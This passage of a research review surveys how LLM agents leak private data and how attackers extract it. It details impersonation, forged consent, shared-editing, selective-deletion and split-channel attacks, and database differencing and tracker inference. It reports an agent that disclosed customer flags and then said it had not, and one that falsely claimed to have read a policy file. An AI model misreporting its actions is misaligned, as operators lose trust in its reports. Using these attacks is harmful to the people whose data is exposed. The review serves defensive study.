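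The nine models disclosed at least one forbidden fact in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, in large part because it shared less overall, passing on only 53% of the needed facts. GPT-5 passed on 93% and disclosed forbidden facts in 27.8% of cases. Across models and recipients, agents that conveyed more of the needed facts also tended to leak more, with a moderate correlation of 0.40.

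The disclosure rate also depended on the recipient. GPT-5 disclosed forbidden information in 36% of messages to superiors, 24% of those to subordinates and about 17% of those to outsiders. Models apparently exercise some caution with outsiders but share information more freely with superiors.

GPT-5 leaked more when asked to be thorough, and its violation rate nearly doubled when it was given specific material to draw on. The second result is less damning than it sounds, because in the published example the user explicitly tells the agent to mention that management has discussed putting the recipient on a performance plan. Many employers would blame the manager for that disclosure.

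Some of the other labels are debatable too. Three office workers who reviewed a sample agreed with the benchmark's labels for 82.5% to 95% of the facts, and with one another for 81% to 88.5%. Scoring errors probably make the leakage rates too low, since the automated judge had missed a disclosure in 38 of its 43 disagreements with the human majority.

The Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes tested agents with more realistic tools and on whole tasks, such as welcoming a new employee or processing a refund. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes the round published in June 2026, which used 12 tasks and three unnamed models. Each institute built its own test system and ran every task ten times per model, for a total of 720 runs. A fourth model played the user and graded the runs against specific yes-or-no questions for each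 task. The researchers left out safety questions about steps that an agent never reached, so that an agent couldn't look safe by failing early.

The agents met 80% to 100% of the individual safety criteria, depending on the model, test system and set of tasks. But only 15% to 58% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, and one failure is enough to expose someone. In Korea's runs of a task that involved writing up security problems, the models met at least 97% of the correctness criteria, but only 10% of the runs were fully safe.

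Baek and colleagues sort the failures into five types. An agent may fail to recognise sensitive data, misjudge the audience, break a stated policy, use more data than the task needs, or open records outside the task. The agents protected passwords and access keys well but did worse when sensitivity depended on context. When one model wrote public help articles from internal support records, it met all the correctness criteria in Korea's runs but only 58.3% of the safety criteria.

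In another task, a customer asks about a late laptop and presses for the supplier's name and prices. This customer falls between an ordinary user and someone deliberately extracting information. Two of the models fully completed the task in every Singapore run, but none of those runs was fully safe. The third model was safe every time.

In the refund task, the customer's record carried an internal warning. The agent correctly noted in its reasoning that it should escalate the case without revealing the warning, but it then sent the customer a message listing the "critical" risk level, the watchlist status and the concerns about past refunds. Afterwards it reported that it had not revealed the flags, so an operator who relied on that report would have missed the disclosure.

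### Whether newer models solve it

The simplest reply to these findings is that models will improve. Two studies of models released in 2026 both found very large differences between the models.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of a model and an agent framework (the software that runs the model and connects it to tools) on 936 tasks. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a candidate, and the agent includes a background-check record in its message to the hiring manager. The table shows eight of the combinations.

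| Model and framework | Leaked in a single run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Grok 4.6, OpenAI Agents SDK | 88.1% | 95.7% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 88.4% | 97.4% |
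| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates are far higher than an ordinary office should expect, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. They also worded requests to invite oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, and did not tell the agents the disclosure rules. The comparisons between agents are more informative. Every combination completed at least 93% of the tasks, so the lower leak rates can't be explained just by agents failing to do the work. Claude Opus 5's leak rate was 11 percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, so knowing which model an agent runs is not enough to judge how safe it is.

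Leakage also varied with the kind of information. On average, the agents leaked 84.7% of personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details, but 29.4% of social security numbers and 17.1% of credit card details. This resembles Ma and colleagues' finding that a human-resources agent disclosed performance ratings but never pay. Models seem better at protecting information that looks secret in any setting than facts that are sensitive only when a particular reader sees them.

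Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, found an even wider range of leak rates in 117 scenarios involving personal apps. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8%, but it declined to act in 41.9%. These scenarios, too, came from a search for cases that make agents leak. The agents read the apps' contents as prepared text. When Opus 4.7 had to operate the apps itself, it leaked in 6 of the 14 runs that produced a message or other output.

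One of those six shows how hard the judgement can be. The user asked the agent to check a to-do list and send Nora a quick message "with the remaining". Opus sent all 12 unfinished items, including errands involving a vet and a plumber that the benchmark marks as private. A careful assistant might have left those out, but the user's words can easily be read as a request for the whole list.

A model can be both useful and fairly discreet, as Opus 4.7 was on the prepared text and one of the institutes' three models was on half the tasks. But more capable models are not reliably more discreet. Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked about as often as Gemini 3.7 Flash. In Fu and colleagues' test, GPT-5 broke the rule more often than the older GPT-4o, and larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than smaller ones, perhaps because the small ones overlooked details in long documents. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason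 helped only slightly.

### Whether privacy instructions solve it

An operator can also tell the agent to be careful, but the effect depends heavily on what the instruction asks the model to do. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes a prompt called PrivacyChecker. Before writing, the model must list the sender, recipient, subject and type of each planned flow of information and decide whether to allow it. Goel and Gurevych's instruction has the agent name the recipient and the norms that apply to that person.

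| Test | Instruction | Leakage without and with it | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Yagoubi and colleagues, final answers | General privacy prompt | 48% to 19% | Not given for this prompt |
| El Yagoubi and colleagues, messages and memory | The same prompt | 31% to 29% | Not given for this prompt |
| Fu and colleagues, GPT-5 | General privacy prompt | 27.8% to 21.3% | Needed facts conveyed fell from 93% to 81% |
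| Fu and colleagues, GPT-5 | Reason about roles and each fact | 27.8% to 22.1% | Needed facts conveyed fell from 93% to 85% |
| Goel and Gurevych, three models | Name the recipient and the norms | 51.7% to 16.2% | Outputs with all required items rose from 63% to 86% |
| Microsoft, GPT-4o | PrivacyChecker | 33.1% to 8.3% | Task completion preserved |

Goel and Gurevych provide the best evidence for instructions. Their three prompts reduced leakage by 33 to 36 points while making the agents more useful, though the leakage figures leave out runs in which the agent declined to act. Having a separate model edit each draft also reduced leakage, but only 22.5% of the outputs then contained everything the recipient needed. The prompts probably improved usefulness partly because there was so much room for improvement, as GPT-5.4 had been refusing two tasks in five. In Fu and colleagues' test, by contrast,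 GPT-5 already conveyed 93% of the needed facts, so extra caution could do little except remove some of them.

A vague reminder to be discreet prevents less leakage than a procedure such as PrivacyChecker. When Microsoft gave OpenAI's o3 a prompt about discretion, leakage was 17.4% in a written test and 24.3% in a live test, where the model used working email and document tools. With PrivacyChecker, the rates were 7.3% and 6.7%. The advantage was smaller in workflows with three tools, where leakage in the live test was 16.7% with PrivacyChecker and 28.6% with the reminder.

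Microsoft also tried training smaller models by rewarding them for completing a task using only appropriate information. Qwen2.5-14B's leakage rate fell from 52.9% to 33.9% with almost no loss of helpfulness, but Llama 3.1 8B did not improve.

Instructions reduced leaks least in internal channels. El Yagoubi and colleagues' prompt cut leaks in final answers by more than half but hardly changed what the agents sent one another or stored. Their test used a smaller, separately chosen set of scenarios, which may explain why its internal leak rates start much lower than those in the main results. *MNC* (2026), which proposes rules for what agents may tell each other, likewise reports that prompting can leave substantial clues to private facts in internal channels. If the company worries about salaries appearing in its logs, it would do better to keep salary data from the agents.

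Even a specific rule works only if the agent reads and follows it. In the institutes' earlier round of 11 tasks and 660 runs, the agents had data-handling guidelines for each task and explicit instructions to follow them, but they still leaked data. The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes one case in which an agent got an error when it tried to open the company's data-sharing policy. The agent claimed to have read the file, then made up its own policy and followed it.

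## Disclosure under persuasion

So far the planner has needed only an average, and any leak came from an agent that shared more than it had to. Suppose instead that the planner tries to talk the agent into revealing Dana's salary. The planner can invent reasons, claim to be someone else and try again after a refusal, but it doesn't plant instructions in the data or tamper with a tool.

In most studies of this kind of persuasion, the target is a personal agent that holds private information, and the attacker is a third party who writes to it, often through another agent. The planner, by contrast, is the company's own user, so the company knows who has logged in and can limit what its agents fetch. The findings still apply to the full-result design, where the agent bases its decision about what to say partly on what the planner tells it.

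### Direct requests and plausible reasons

The simplest attack is to ask for the private information directly. *TRAP* (Moon, Nam et al., 2026) tested 22 models on 500 cases, some of which involved payslips or human-resources records. Each case had a task that required a private field, such as a bank account number, and a separate question that simply asked for that field. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the value in 93.4% of cases. The model that disclosed the value least often still did so in 61.6% of cases, and it completed only a third of the tasks.

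Moon and colleagues count these answers as leaks because a login does not prove who is at the keyboard. A curious coworker could be using the payroll officer's session. However, the test put each document in the user's message, so a model could reasonably assume the person asking had already seen it. The rates may therefore be a poor measure of how well models protect data that the company fetched from elsewhere.

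A model that refuses to state a fact may still hand over the document that contains it. For example, if the agent refuses to state Dana's salary, the planner could ask for the department's pay file instead. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with live agents that managed email accounts. One agent refused to give a stranger the social security number in an email, but disclosed it, along with bank and medical details, when asked for the whole email. Another agent, told that time was running out, returned a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine that were unrelated to the person asking. These are single incidents involving agents with very broad access, and other attempts at manipulation failed, so they show that such leaks happen but not how often.

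An attacker can also make the request sound like part of the job. In *ConVerse*, Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi (2025) paired a user's assistant with the agent of a travel, property or insurance business. The assistant could read the user's emails, finances and medical history. The business's agent helped with the task but also asked for details it did not need, typically in its second or third turn, and often presented the questions as standard procedure. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), which uses the same test, explains that the business's agent drops an attempt after a few turns if the assistant resists. A more persistent attacker might therefore succeed more often.

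The benchmark contains 611 such attempts to extract private information. In travel planning, they succeeded 27.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 88.5% against GPT-5. Gomaa and colleagues found that models that made better plans tended to leak more, and they see a basic tension between planning well and protecting privacy. That tension seems to be only part of the explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 95.2% of the required parts of a plan and GPT-5 completed 96.6%, with similar quality ratings, but Claude leaked in only 55.8% of cases.

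Information relevant to the task was the hardest to protect. In the insurance and property tests, Claude Sonnet 4 gave away more than 90% of the targeted details that were useful for the task, compared with 58% and 72% of unrelated ones. Often it should have shared the useful details in a less specific form. An estate agent needs to know that a buyer wants a guest room for family visits, but not who visits, how often or from where. Similarly, in the payroll case, an assistant can give the planner an average instead of the individual salaries. The assistants in these tests had no trusted source for checking the business's claims and no user to consult.

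### Attackers and defenders that improve in turns

People wrote or reviewed the attacks in those tests in advance, whereas a determined attacker would learn from each refusal. Zhang and Yang (2025) automated that process in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, using a framework that later work calls SPR. In each simulation, one agent sends private information to a second, which is supposed to protect it, and a third tries to obtain it. In one scenario, a lawyer's agent knows what crimes a client is accused of, and the lawyer's pen pal wants to find out.

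The search first improves the attacker. In each round, it tries 30 versions of the attacker's instructions, chooses the most successful and runs that one ten more times to check that the result was not luck. A language model then reads transcripts of the most damaging runs and writes new instructions. If one version beats all its predecessors, the search uses that version's transcripts to improve all 30. After ten rounds, the attacker's instructions stay fixed while a similar search improves the defender, which must use the same instructions in all five training scenarios. The search then returns to improving the attacker.

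Zhang and Yang mainly measure "leak velocity", which reflects how much information leaks and how soon. It is 100% if the defender reveals everything in its first action, lower if the information comes out later, and zero if nothing leaks.

| Attacker | Defender | Leak velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly | Has a general instruction to protect privacy | 3.4% |
| Invents consent and urgency | Has the same general instruction | 76.0% |
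| Invents consent and urgency | Must get consent from the person whom the data concerns | 2.5% |
| Impersonates that person | Must get consent from that person | 42.2% |
| Impersonates that person | Follows a consent procedure with identity checks | 7.1% |

The attacker sent a message from its own account, claiming to be the data's owner and giving consent, then asked for the data under its own name. Zhang and Yang think this crude impersonation would never work on a person. In a small trial with a real Outlook account, it worked on GPT-5.1 in three of five attempts. More reasoning rarely helped, because the models typically stated at the start of their reasoning that they had consent. With the simpler consent rule, one open model's leak velocity rose from 11.7% to 25.2% when it reasoned for much longer.

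The final defence is a prompt that sets out a procedure with two states. When a request for information arrives, the agent checks the sender's identity, ignores any forwarded consent and asks the data owner for permission. It then waits for the owner to answer from the right account, and until then gives the requester only a fixed reply. Zhang and Yang could not find an attack that did better against this prompt. The prompt also kept leak velocity below 5% in 100 other scenarios.

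In harmless conversations, the procedure initially reduced the share of the agent's actions that were helpful from 93.4% under the original instructions to 31.2%. Zhang and Yang raised the share to 96.2% by adding one sentence that told the agent to deal promptly with anything unrelated to sensitive information.

### Disclosure that does not look like disclosure

The procedure starts only if the model recognises a request for information. Shim and colleagues designed three attacks around that condition, and none needs a forged identity or an injected command.

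Their first attack presents disclosure as shared editing. The attacker fills in part of a shared page and invites the agent to complete the rest. The agent writes private information into the page because it treats the task as collaboration. A planner could similarly ask for help completing a budget sheet that has a row for every employee.

In the second attack, the attacker lists true and false statements about someone and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing private, but the statements it leaves are the true ones. A database's refusals can reveal what it holds in a similar way. If the planner lists several possible salaries for Dana and the agent deletes all but 80 thousand, the planner learns Dana's salary. The attack works only if the list includes the truth, but such a list is not hard to produce for a salary.

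The third attack splits the request and the answer across two channels. The attacker sends a message asking the agent to reply only that it has finished, and uses a shared page to ask for the details. The reply contains nothing sensitive, and the agent doesn't connect the page with the conversation in which it should have sought consent.

Shim and colleagues ran these attacks three times in each of 105 scenarios, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent. They also extended Zhang and Yang's search by one round for each side. The extra attack round produced reasons to skip the consent step, such as an emergency or a claim that someone had hacked the owner's email. The table shows the share of private items leaked.

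| Attack | Simple consent rule | Consent procedure | Procedure after another round of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating the owner | 3.4% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Reasons to skip consent | 3.6% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Shared editing | 31.8% | 52.2% | 51.8% |
| Selective deletion | 54.7% | 75.6% | 69.7% |
| Split channels | 13.3% | 43.8% | 39.7% |

The consent procedure leaked 1.9% to 3.0% of items under the earlier attacks and 43.8% to 75.6% under the new ones. It also did worse than the simple rule it replaced. For the split-channel attack, Shim and colleagues attribute this to the simple rule's broader check, which covered everything the agent sent. The search apparently produced a prompt that was very good at stopping the attacks used during the search but gave weaker protection against others.

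### Whether a model can guard its own disclosures

Shim and colleagues conclude that the problem is structural because "the enforcement mechanism and the attack surface coincide". Whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who is asking and why, and much of the model's information about this comes from text the adversary writes. The model also classifies whether something is a disclosure at all, so an adversary who changes that classification bypasses every later check.

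The adversary does not control all the evidence available to the model. In the impersonation attack, the email system correctly showed which account had sent the message, but the model ignored it. Ordinary code could have compared the account with the claimed name and rejected the message every time. But such code cannot tell whether an edit to a shared page reveals a diagnosis, so anyone who argues for relying on the model's judgement there has to show that it can become reliable enough.

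Better models and better training help. Under the simple consent rule, impersonation produced a leak velocity of 42.2% for GPT-4.1-mini and 6.8% for the larger GPT-4.1. But that attack was tuned to the smaller model, and when Zhang and Yang searched for attacks on GPT-4.1, they eventually found serious weaknesses.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents*, tested training more directly. In their defence, a small second model advises the agent on what it may share after the agent reads something new, such as an email. They trained this adviser on conversations in which the agent had leaked private information, and compared it with an improved privacy prompt and with a trained guard model that could block outgoing messages. The figures show the proportion of private items that stayed private, first against attacks tuned to the old defences and then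 against attacks tuned to the new ones.

| Defence | Attacks tuned to the old defence | Attacks tuned to the new defence |
|---|---|---|
| Improved prompt | 89.0% | 55.1% |
| Trained guard | 80.2% | 50.3% |
| Trained adviser | 89.7% | 79.5% |

The adviser leaked much less than the others, but it still disclosed a fifth of the private items. This gives some reason for optimism about training, especially since Shim and colleagues did not test the adviser. They tried the shared-editing attack on only three agent models, all well behind the strongest models of 2026, so current models may resist it better.

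Moon and colleagues argue that no such improvement can provide a guarantee. Language models choose words using softmax, a function that gives every possible next token a probability above zero. A prompt can make the model very unlikely to output Dana's salary, but it can't make this impossible, and an attacker can keep trying. The column constraint described earlier avoids this problem because it rules out forbidden columns entirely. Even without that constraint, the probability of a leak can be extremely small, so measured leak rates matter more to a company than the theorem.

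A separate checking model may not fully resolve the structural objection that the agent judges itself, because the checker often reads the same text. Wen and colleagues found that their guard, before training, treated private information as safe to share because it had reached the agent without being blocked. After training, requests could still get past the guard with small changes in wording. It also blocked messages without explaining how to fix them, so agents sometimes kept resending them and then stopped trying to share even the permitted parts.

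Shim and colleagues found a similar weakness in PrivacyChecker, the Microsoft tool that reviews each planned flow of information. In a test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the attacker's page described the exchange as coordinating medical treatment. The checker used that description and approved the disclosure, and the selective-deletion attack obtained 34.7% of the private items. PrivacyChecker's verdict was only advisory, so the agent could have shared the information even if the checker had rejected the disclosure.

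Shim and colleagues also tested the output filter from *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* without its usual input filter. The new attacks extracted 54% to 64% of private items, and the agent completed only a quarter of harmless tasks. Their own defence, FlowSeal, uses a more independent checker. It also asks a model whether an output reveals private data, but code decides when to ask, and the model sees only the protected records and the proposed output. The objection therefore applies most strongly to a model that relies on the adversary's account of the situation or decides for itself when a check is necessary.

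The remaining option is for the agent to ask a person. Zhang and Yang's consent procedure does this in principle, but their simulated data owner never answered. Every disclosure therefore counted as wrong, and an agent that shared nothing would have had a perfect privacy score. When Shim and colleagues had the owner always agree to legitimate requests, the procedure delivered 66.6% of the requested items. Neither experiment shows whether a real person would notice that a request was suspicious.

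Consent also protects no one if the agent fails to ask for it, which is how the shared-editing attack succeeds. At the payroll company, a program outside the model would have to hold back every message and edit that might contain salary data until someone approved it. The company would need to choose the approver carefully. Dana would probably refuse to release the salary, but a payroll officer might accept a colleague's plausible explanation, and anyone who approves dozens of harmless messages a day may stop reading them closely.

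## Working out restricted facts from permitted answers

The planner can also learn Dana's salary from an agent that follows every rule, whereas persuasion works only if the agent discloses something it should have withheld.

Suppose Dana is the department's only manager. The planner asks for the average salary of all five employees, which is 60 thousand, and then for the average of everyone below manager, which is 55 thousand. Subtracting 220 from 300 gives Dana's 80 thousand, just as it did when Dana changed departments, but now nobody has to move. Each question asks for an average over several people, so the company's rule permits both answers. In general, if *n* people average *A* and the same people without Dana average *B*, Dana's salary is

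*nA* − (*n* − 1)*B*.

This is called a differencing attack. Rounding the answers helps only a little. If the system rounds each average to the nearest thousand, the planner's estimate is off by at most 5 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 4.5 thousand, so it still shows that Dana earns far more than everyone else. The planner may not need the second answer. Anyone who already knows that the other four earn 220 thousand in total can work out Dana's pay from the department average alone.

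Dobkin, Jones and Lipton described this gap in permission checks in *Secure Databases* (1979), observing that even the more sophisticated access controls of their day had "no notion of a history of information already given out". Denning and Denning, in *Data Security*, therefore distinguish access controls, which determine which data a user may read, from inference controls, which aim to stop users from deducing confidential facts from a series of statistical answers.

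### Minimum group sizes and trackers

The obvious inference control is a minimum group size. A rule that every average must cover at least four people would still let the planner get both averages above, which cover five people and four. It would block a request for the average pay of the department's managers, because Dana is the only one.

In *The Tracker* (1979), Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed that this weakness is very general. Their example is a database of 12 university employees that reports totals only for groups of 2 to 10 people. The upper limit is necessary because anyone who has the totals for 11 people and for all 12 can subtract to get the remaining person's figure.

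The questioner knows that an employee named Dodd is the only female computer science professor, and wants to know her salary. The database refuses a query about that group because it has one member. So the questioner asks for the total salary of all women, which is $90,000, and of all women except computer science professors, which is $75,000. The database answers both queries because these groups have five and four members. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. The group of women who are not computer science professors is called a tracker.

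That tracker works only for Dodd, but a "general tracker" works for everyone in the database. Let *k* be the minimum group size and *n* the number of records. Any group *T* with at least 2*k* and at most *n* − 2*k* members will do. To get the total for a forbidden small group *C*, the questioner asks for the total of everyone who is in *C* or in *T*, and then for the total of everyone who is in *C* or not in *T*. Each person outside *C* belongs to exactly one of these two groups, and each person in *C* belongs to both. The two totals together therefore count the whole database once and *C* a second time:

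total(*C*) = total(*C* or *T*) + total(*C* or not *T*) − total(everyone).

The database would not give the total for everyone, but the questioner can get it by adding the totals for *T* and for not *T*. If *T* is the seven men, the calculation for Dodd, in thousands of dollars, is 119 + 90 − 194 = 15.

A suitable *T* is usually easy to find, since something as simple as "all men" may qualify. Raising the minimum group size doesn't help much. A general tracker can exist until the minimum exceeds a quarter of the database, and a related method using two groups can work until it exceeds a third. Denning and colleagues conclude that severe limits on group size can make a database useless for statistics without protecting its records.

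The attacks Denning and colleagues describe depend on the questioner being free to choose groups. With a view that offers only whole-department averages, the planner could not ask about everyone below manager. However, Denning and colleagues also assume that the records do not change during the attack. If they do change, for example because Dana moves to another department, the questioner can use the same view to get the department's average both with and without Dana.

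### Reconstruction from many answers

Subtraction finds one salary at a time, but an attacker with enough answers can recover nearly the whole database, even if every answer contains a small error. *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) models a database as *n* bits, one per person. A user can choose any group and ask how many of its members have a 1. At the payroll company, the bit might record whether someone earns more than 60 thousand.

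Suppose the company has 10,000 employees and no answer is wrong by more than 10. An attacker who could ask about every possible group could discard every candidate list of bits that disagrees with any answer by more than 10. The true list survives. Any other surviving list may wrongly mark 1 for a group of people whose true bit is 0. The true count for that group is 0, so the system's answer was at most 10. The surviving list's count must be within 10 of that answer, so the group has at most 20 members. By the same reasoning, the list wrongly marks 0 for at most 20 people. Every surviving list is therefore right about at least 9,960 employees.

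Asking about every group is impractical, because 10,000 people form 2^10,000 of them. But Dinur and Nissim proved that a far smaller, polynomial amount of work is enough when the errors are well below the square root of *n*, which is 100 in this example. As Dwork and Nissim explain in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, this means that unless users ask few questions relative to the size of the database, preventing a breach takes so much noise that the answers become almost useless.

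Dwork and Nissim suggest protecting very large databases by limiting the number of queries, since the limit may still allow as many as users need. A limit strict enough to protect a five-person department would allow too few. An agent also makes the limit more restrictive, because it may send many queries to answer one question.

### When a refusal is an answer

Another approach, called query auditing, is to check each new question against the earlier answers and refuse it if the answers together would reveal too much. But a refusal can itself reveal information.

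Suppose a system holds three secret numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and has already reported that the largest is 9. The user now asks for the larger of *a* and *b*. If that number is 9, the system can report it, because *c* could still be anything up to 9. If it is below 9, reporting it would prove that *c* is 9, so the system refuses. A user who knows how the system works can therefore conclude from a refusal that *c* is 9.

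A refusal can also reveal a salary. Suppose the planner knows that the highest salary in the department is 80 thousand and asks for the highest salary apart from Dana's. The true answer is 62 thousand. The system refuses to give it to protect Dana, and the refusal shows that Dana earns 80 thousand.

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) solved this by having the auditor decide whether to answer using only the earlier questions, their answers and the new question. The user has the same information and could work out the decision in advance, so a refusal reveals nothing new about the data. In the example with three numbers, the auditor always refuses to give the larger of *a* and *b*, because some of the answers that are still possible would reveal *c*.

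The drawback is that the auditor refuses even when the larger of *a* and *b* is 9 and the answer would have been harmless. A later proposal, *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, tries to avoid some of these refusals. It covers mixtures of sums, maximums, minimums and other statistics, and accounts for what each refusal reveals when deciding whether to answer the next question.

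Averages are easier to audit than maximums, because the auditor often needs to know only who is in each group. The auditor can write the planner's first question as (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the second as (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), with a 1 for each person included. The difference is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the two answers together would reveal Dana's salary, whatever anyone earns. Because the auditor can refuse the second question without looking at any salaries, the refusal reveals nothing about how much Dana earns. Checking who is in each group is not enough if users know the limits of the pay scale. If nobody can earn less than 50 thousand, an average of exactly 50 thousand reveals the pay of everyone in the group, so the auditor has to consider the possible answers again.

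Auditing also has practical drawbacks. The order of questions matters, since a planner who first asks for the average for staff below manager can no longer get the department average. Two planners could also get around the audit by each asking one question and sharing the answers. To prevent that, the company would have to combine their histories, and then one planner's question could cause the other's to be refused.

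When a language model reads the data before deciding whether to refuse, its refusals can reveal information about that data. Simulatable auditing was designed to prevent this leak. In the full-result design, for example, the user-facing agent's refusals can depend on the salaries it holds. A system avoids this leak if it decides whether to refuse before it runs the query.

### Agents that plan the queries

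Someone who wanted to use a tracker in 1979 had to understand the method and write the queries. A data agent can do both for a user who only describes the goal, and it can also join several tables.

Wang and colleagues tested whether data agents prevent this kind of reconstruction. In their example, a user asks for the total tax from all regions and then for the total without the North, which has a single taxpayer. In one version of the attack, the attacker writes a sequence of permitted queries and combines the answers. In the other, the attacker states a single goal, and the agent breaks it into permitted queries and combines the results. For each version, they prepared 25 attacks across five databases and ran them on four open-source agents and two commercial services. They also tested one of the open-source agents, DB-GPT, with four different models.

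| System | Attacker plans the queries | Agent plans the queries |
|---|---|---|
| Four open-source agents, range | 8% to 44% | 20% to 40% |
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 40% |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 4% |
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% |
| DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 8% |
| BigQuery | 12% | 12% |
| Databricks Genie | 0% | 4% |

The commercial services did much better than most of the open-source agents, though each cell covers only 25 attacks, so a 4% success rate means one successful attack. Replacing DeepSeek with another model nearly eliminated successful attacks in which the agent did the planning, but was less effective when the attacker planned the queries. A likely reason is that a single stated goal shows what the user wants, whereas separate queries hide it.

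The rates measure more than inference, because both versions also exploited agents whose database accounts had more access than the user had, and Wang and colleagues counted any unauthorised effect as a success, even one confined to a single reply. They conclude that an agent has to track everything it has disclosed during a session, which amounts to query auditing.

An attacker who wants to plan a sequence also needs to know what the database contains. Some systems show users the SQL they generate so that analysts can check it. In *Unmasking Database Vulnerabilities*, Klisura and Rios (2024) used that SQL to reconstruct database structures they could not see. They sent questions to the system, had GPT-4 interpret the resulting queries, and used its guesses to write better questions. Their F1 score for recovering table names reached 0.99 out of 1 for general-purpose models and 0.78 for models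 trained specifically to write SQL. Table and column names can be sensitive themselves, and they also suggest ways to divide people into groups. For example, an attacker who discovers a column for job grade can use it to leave Dana out of an average.

Dangerous knowledge can be inferred in the same way. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, studied an attacking model that splits a forbidden question into harmless ones, puts them to a safety-trained model and combines the answers. They distinguish a "security adversary", who tries to make a model produce a forbidden output, from an "inferential adversary", who only wants to learn something forbidden. A filter that checks each output can stop a security adversary but may miss an inferential one. They therefore measure how much a series of answers changes the adversary's belief in the correct answer. If the probability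 the adversary assigns to that answer rises from *p* to *p*′, the leakage is *p*′ log(*p*′/*p*). They also proved that any defence that limits this leakage makes the model less useful to honest users, because harmless and harmful questions draw on the same facts. The models they tested are now old, but the argument does not depend on the model.

### Facts spread across several agents

The planner can sometimes work out a restricted fact that no single agent has. Suppose a human-resources agent is allowed to tell the planner that Dana is the only person on grade 9, and a finance agent that grade 9 staff earn 80 thousand on average. The planner can then work out that Dana earns 80 thousand, although neither agent has revealed anybody's salary.

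Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, built 119 scenarios of this kind. Each agent has a table that is harmless by itself. In their main example, one table matches customer numbers to names, another lists purchases and a third lists insurance claims. An attacker who combines the agents' answers learns that a customer called John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is probably checking himself for one. The scenarios also include harmless inferences that require combining answers, so an agent that refuses everything scores badly.

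The attacker, a Qwen3-32B model, receives a correct plan for each scenario and questions the agents one at a time. Patil and colleagues supplied the plan to estimate the most that could leak, so a real attacker might learn less. They compared several defences. In the simplest, each agent reasons step by step about whether to answer, using only its own table. In the "theory of mind" defence, each agent also has the earlier questions and a list of sensitive combinations, and it estimates what the questioner already knows and might be trying to learn. In the collaborative defence, the agents share their histories of questions and answers and vote on each new question, which a single objection blocks.

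| Model and defence | Harmful inference failed | Harmless inference succeeded | Both, in paired scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, simple reasoning | 31.1% | 68.9% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, theory of mind | 88.8% | 57.1% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, collaborative | 86.5% | 70.2% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, simple reasoning | 34.1% | 65.9% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, theory of mind | 96.6% | 52.9% | 50.6% |
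| Gemini 2.5 Pro, collaborative | 89.9% | 69.7% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5, simple reasoning | 70.5% | 63.6% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5, theory of mind | 94.2% | 61.6% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5, collaborative | 88.0% | 66.3% | 57.8% |

With simple reasoning, Qwen and Gemini seem to have offered no protection. Harmful and harmless inferences both failed 31.1% of the time with Qwen, which suggests that the failures came from the attacker's mistakes rather than from the agents recognising danger. This is unsurprising because the agents did not know which combinations were sensitive or what the attacker had asked the other agents.

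When the agents tried to anticipate the questioner's aims, they prevented far more harmful inferences but also became more suspicious of harmless questions. With Gemini, the share of harmless inferences that succeeded fell from 65.9% to 52.9%. The collaborative defence avoided that loss but let through somewhat more harmful inferences. At best, the agents handled both scenarios in a pair correctly only 61.8% of the time.

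GPT-5 did nearly as well without being told to model the questioner. When it was given the list of sensitive combinations and the earlier questions, it stopped 92.1% of harmful inferences, up from 70.5%, with no loss of harmless ones. The same information did not help Qwen. A more capable model may therefore need little more than the relevant facts.

Someone still has to list the sensitive combinations, which is hard to do for a whole company. In the collaborative defence, the agents also share their answers as well as the questions, so the finance agent sees what the human-resources agent said about Dana, contrary to the principle of data minimisation. A separate auditor with access to both histories could avoid that, but would itself become a valuable target for attackers.

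### Judging a question by its history

A model can also learn to recognise dangerous sequences of questions. In *SAFENLIDB*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models to decide whether a question is safe before answering it with SQL. The model receives the database's structure, the privacy rules in plain language, the earlier questions with their SQL, and the new question. It reasons about the risk, then either refuses or returns an SQL query.

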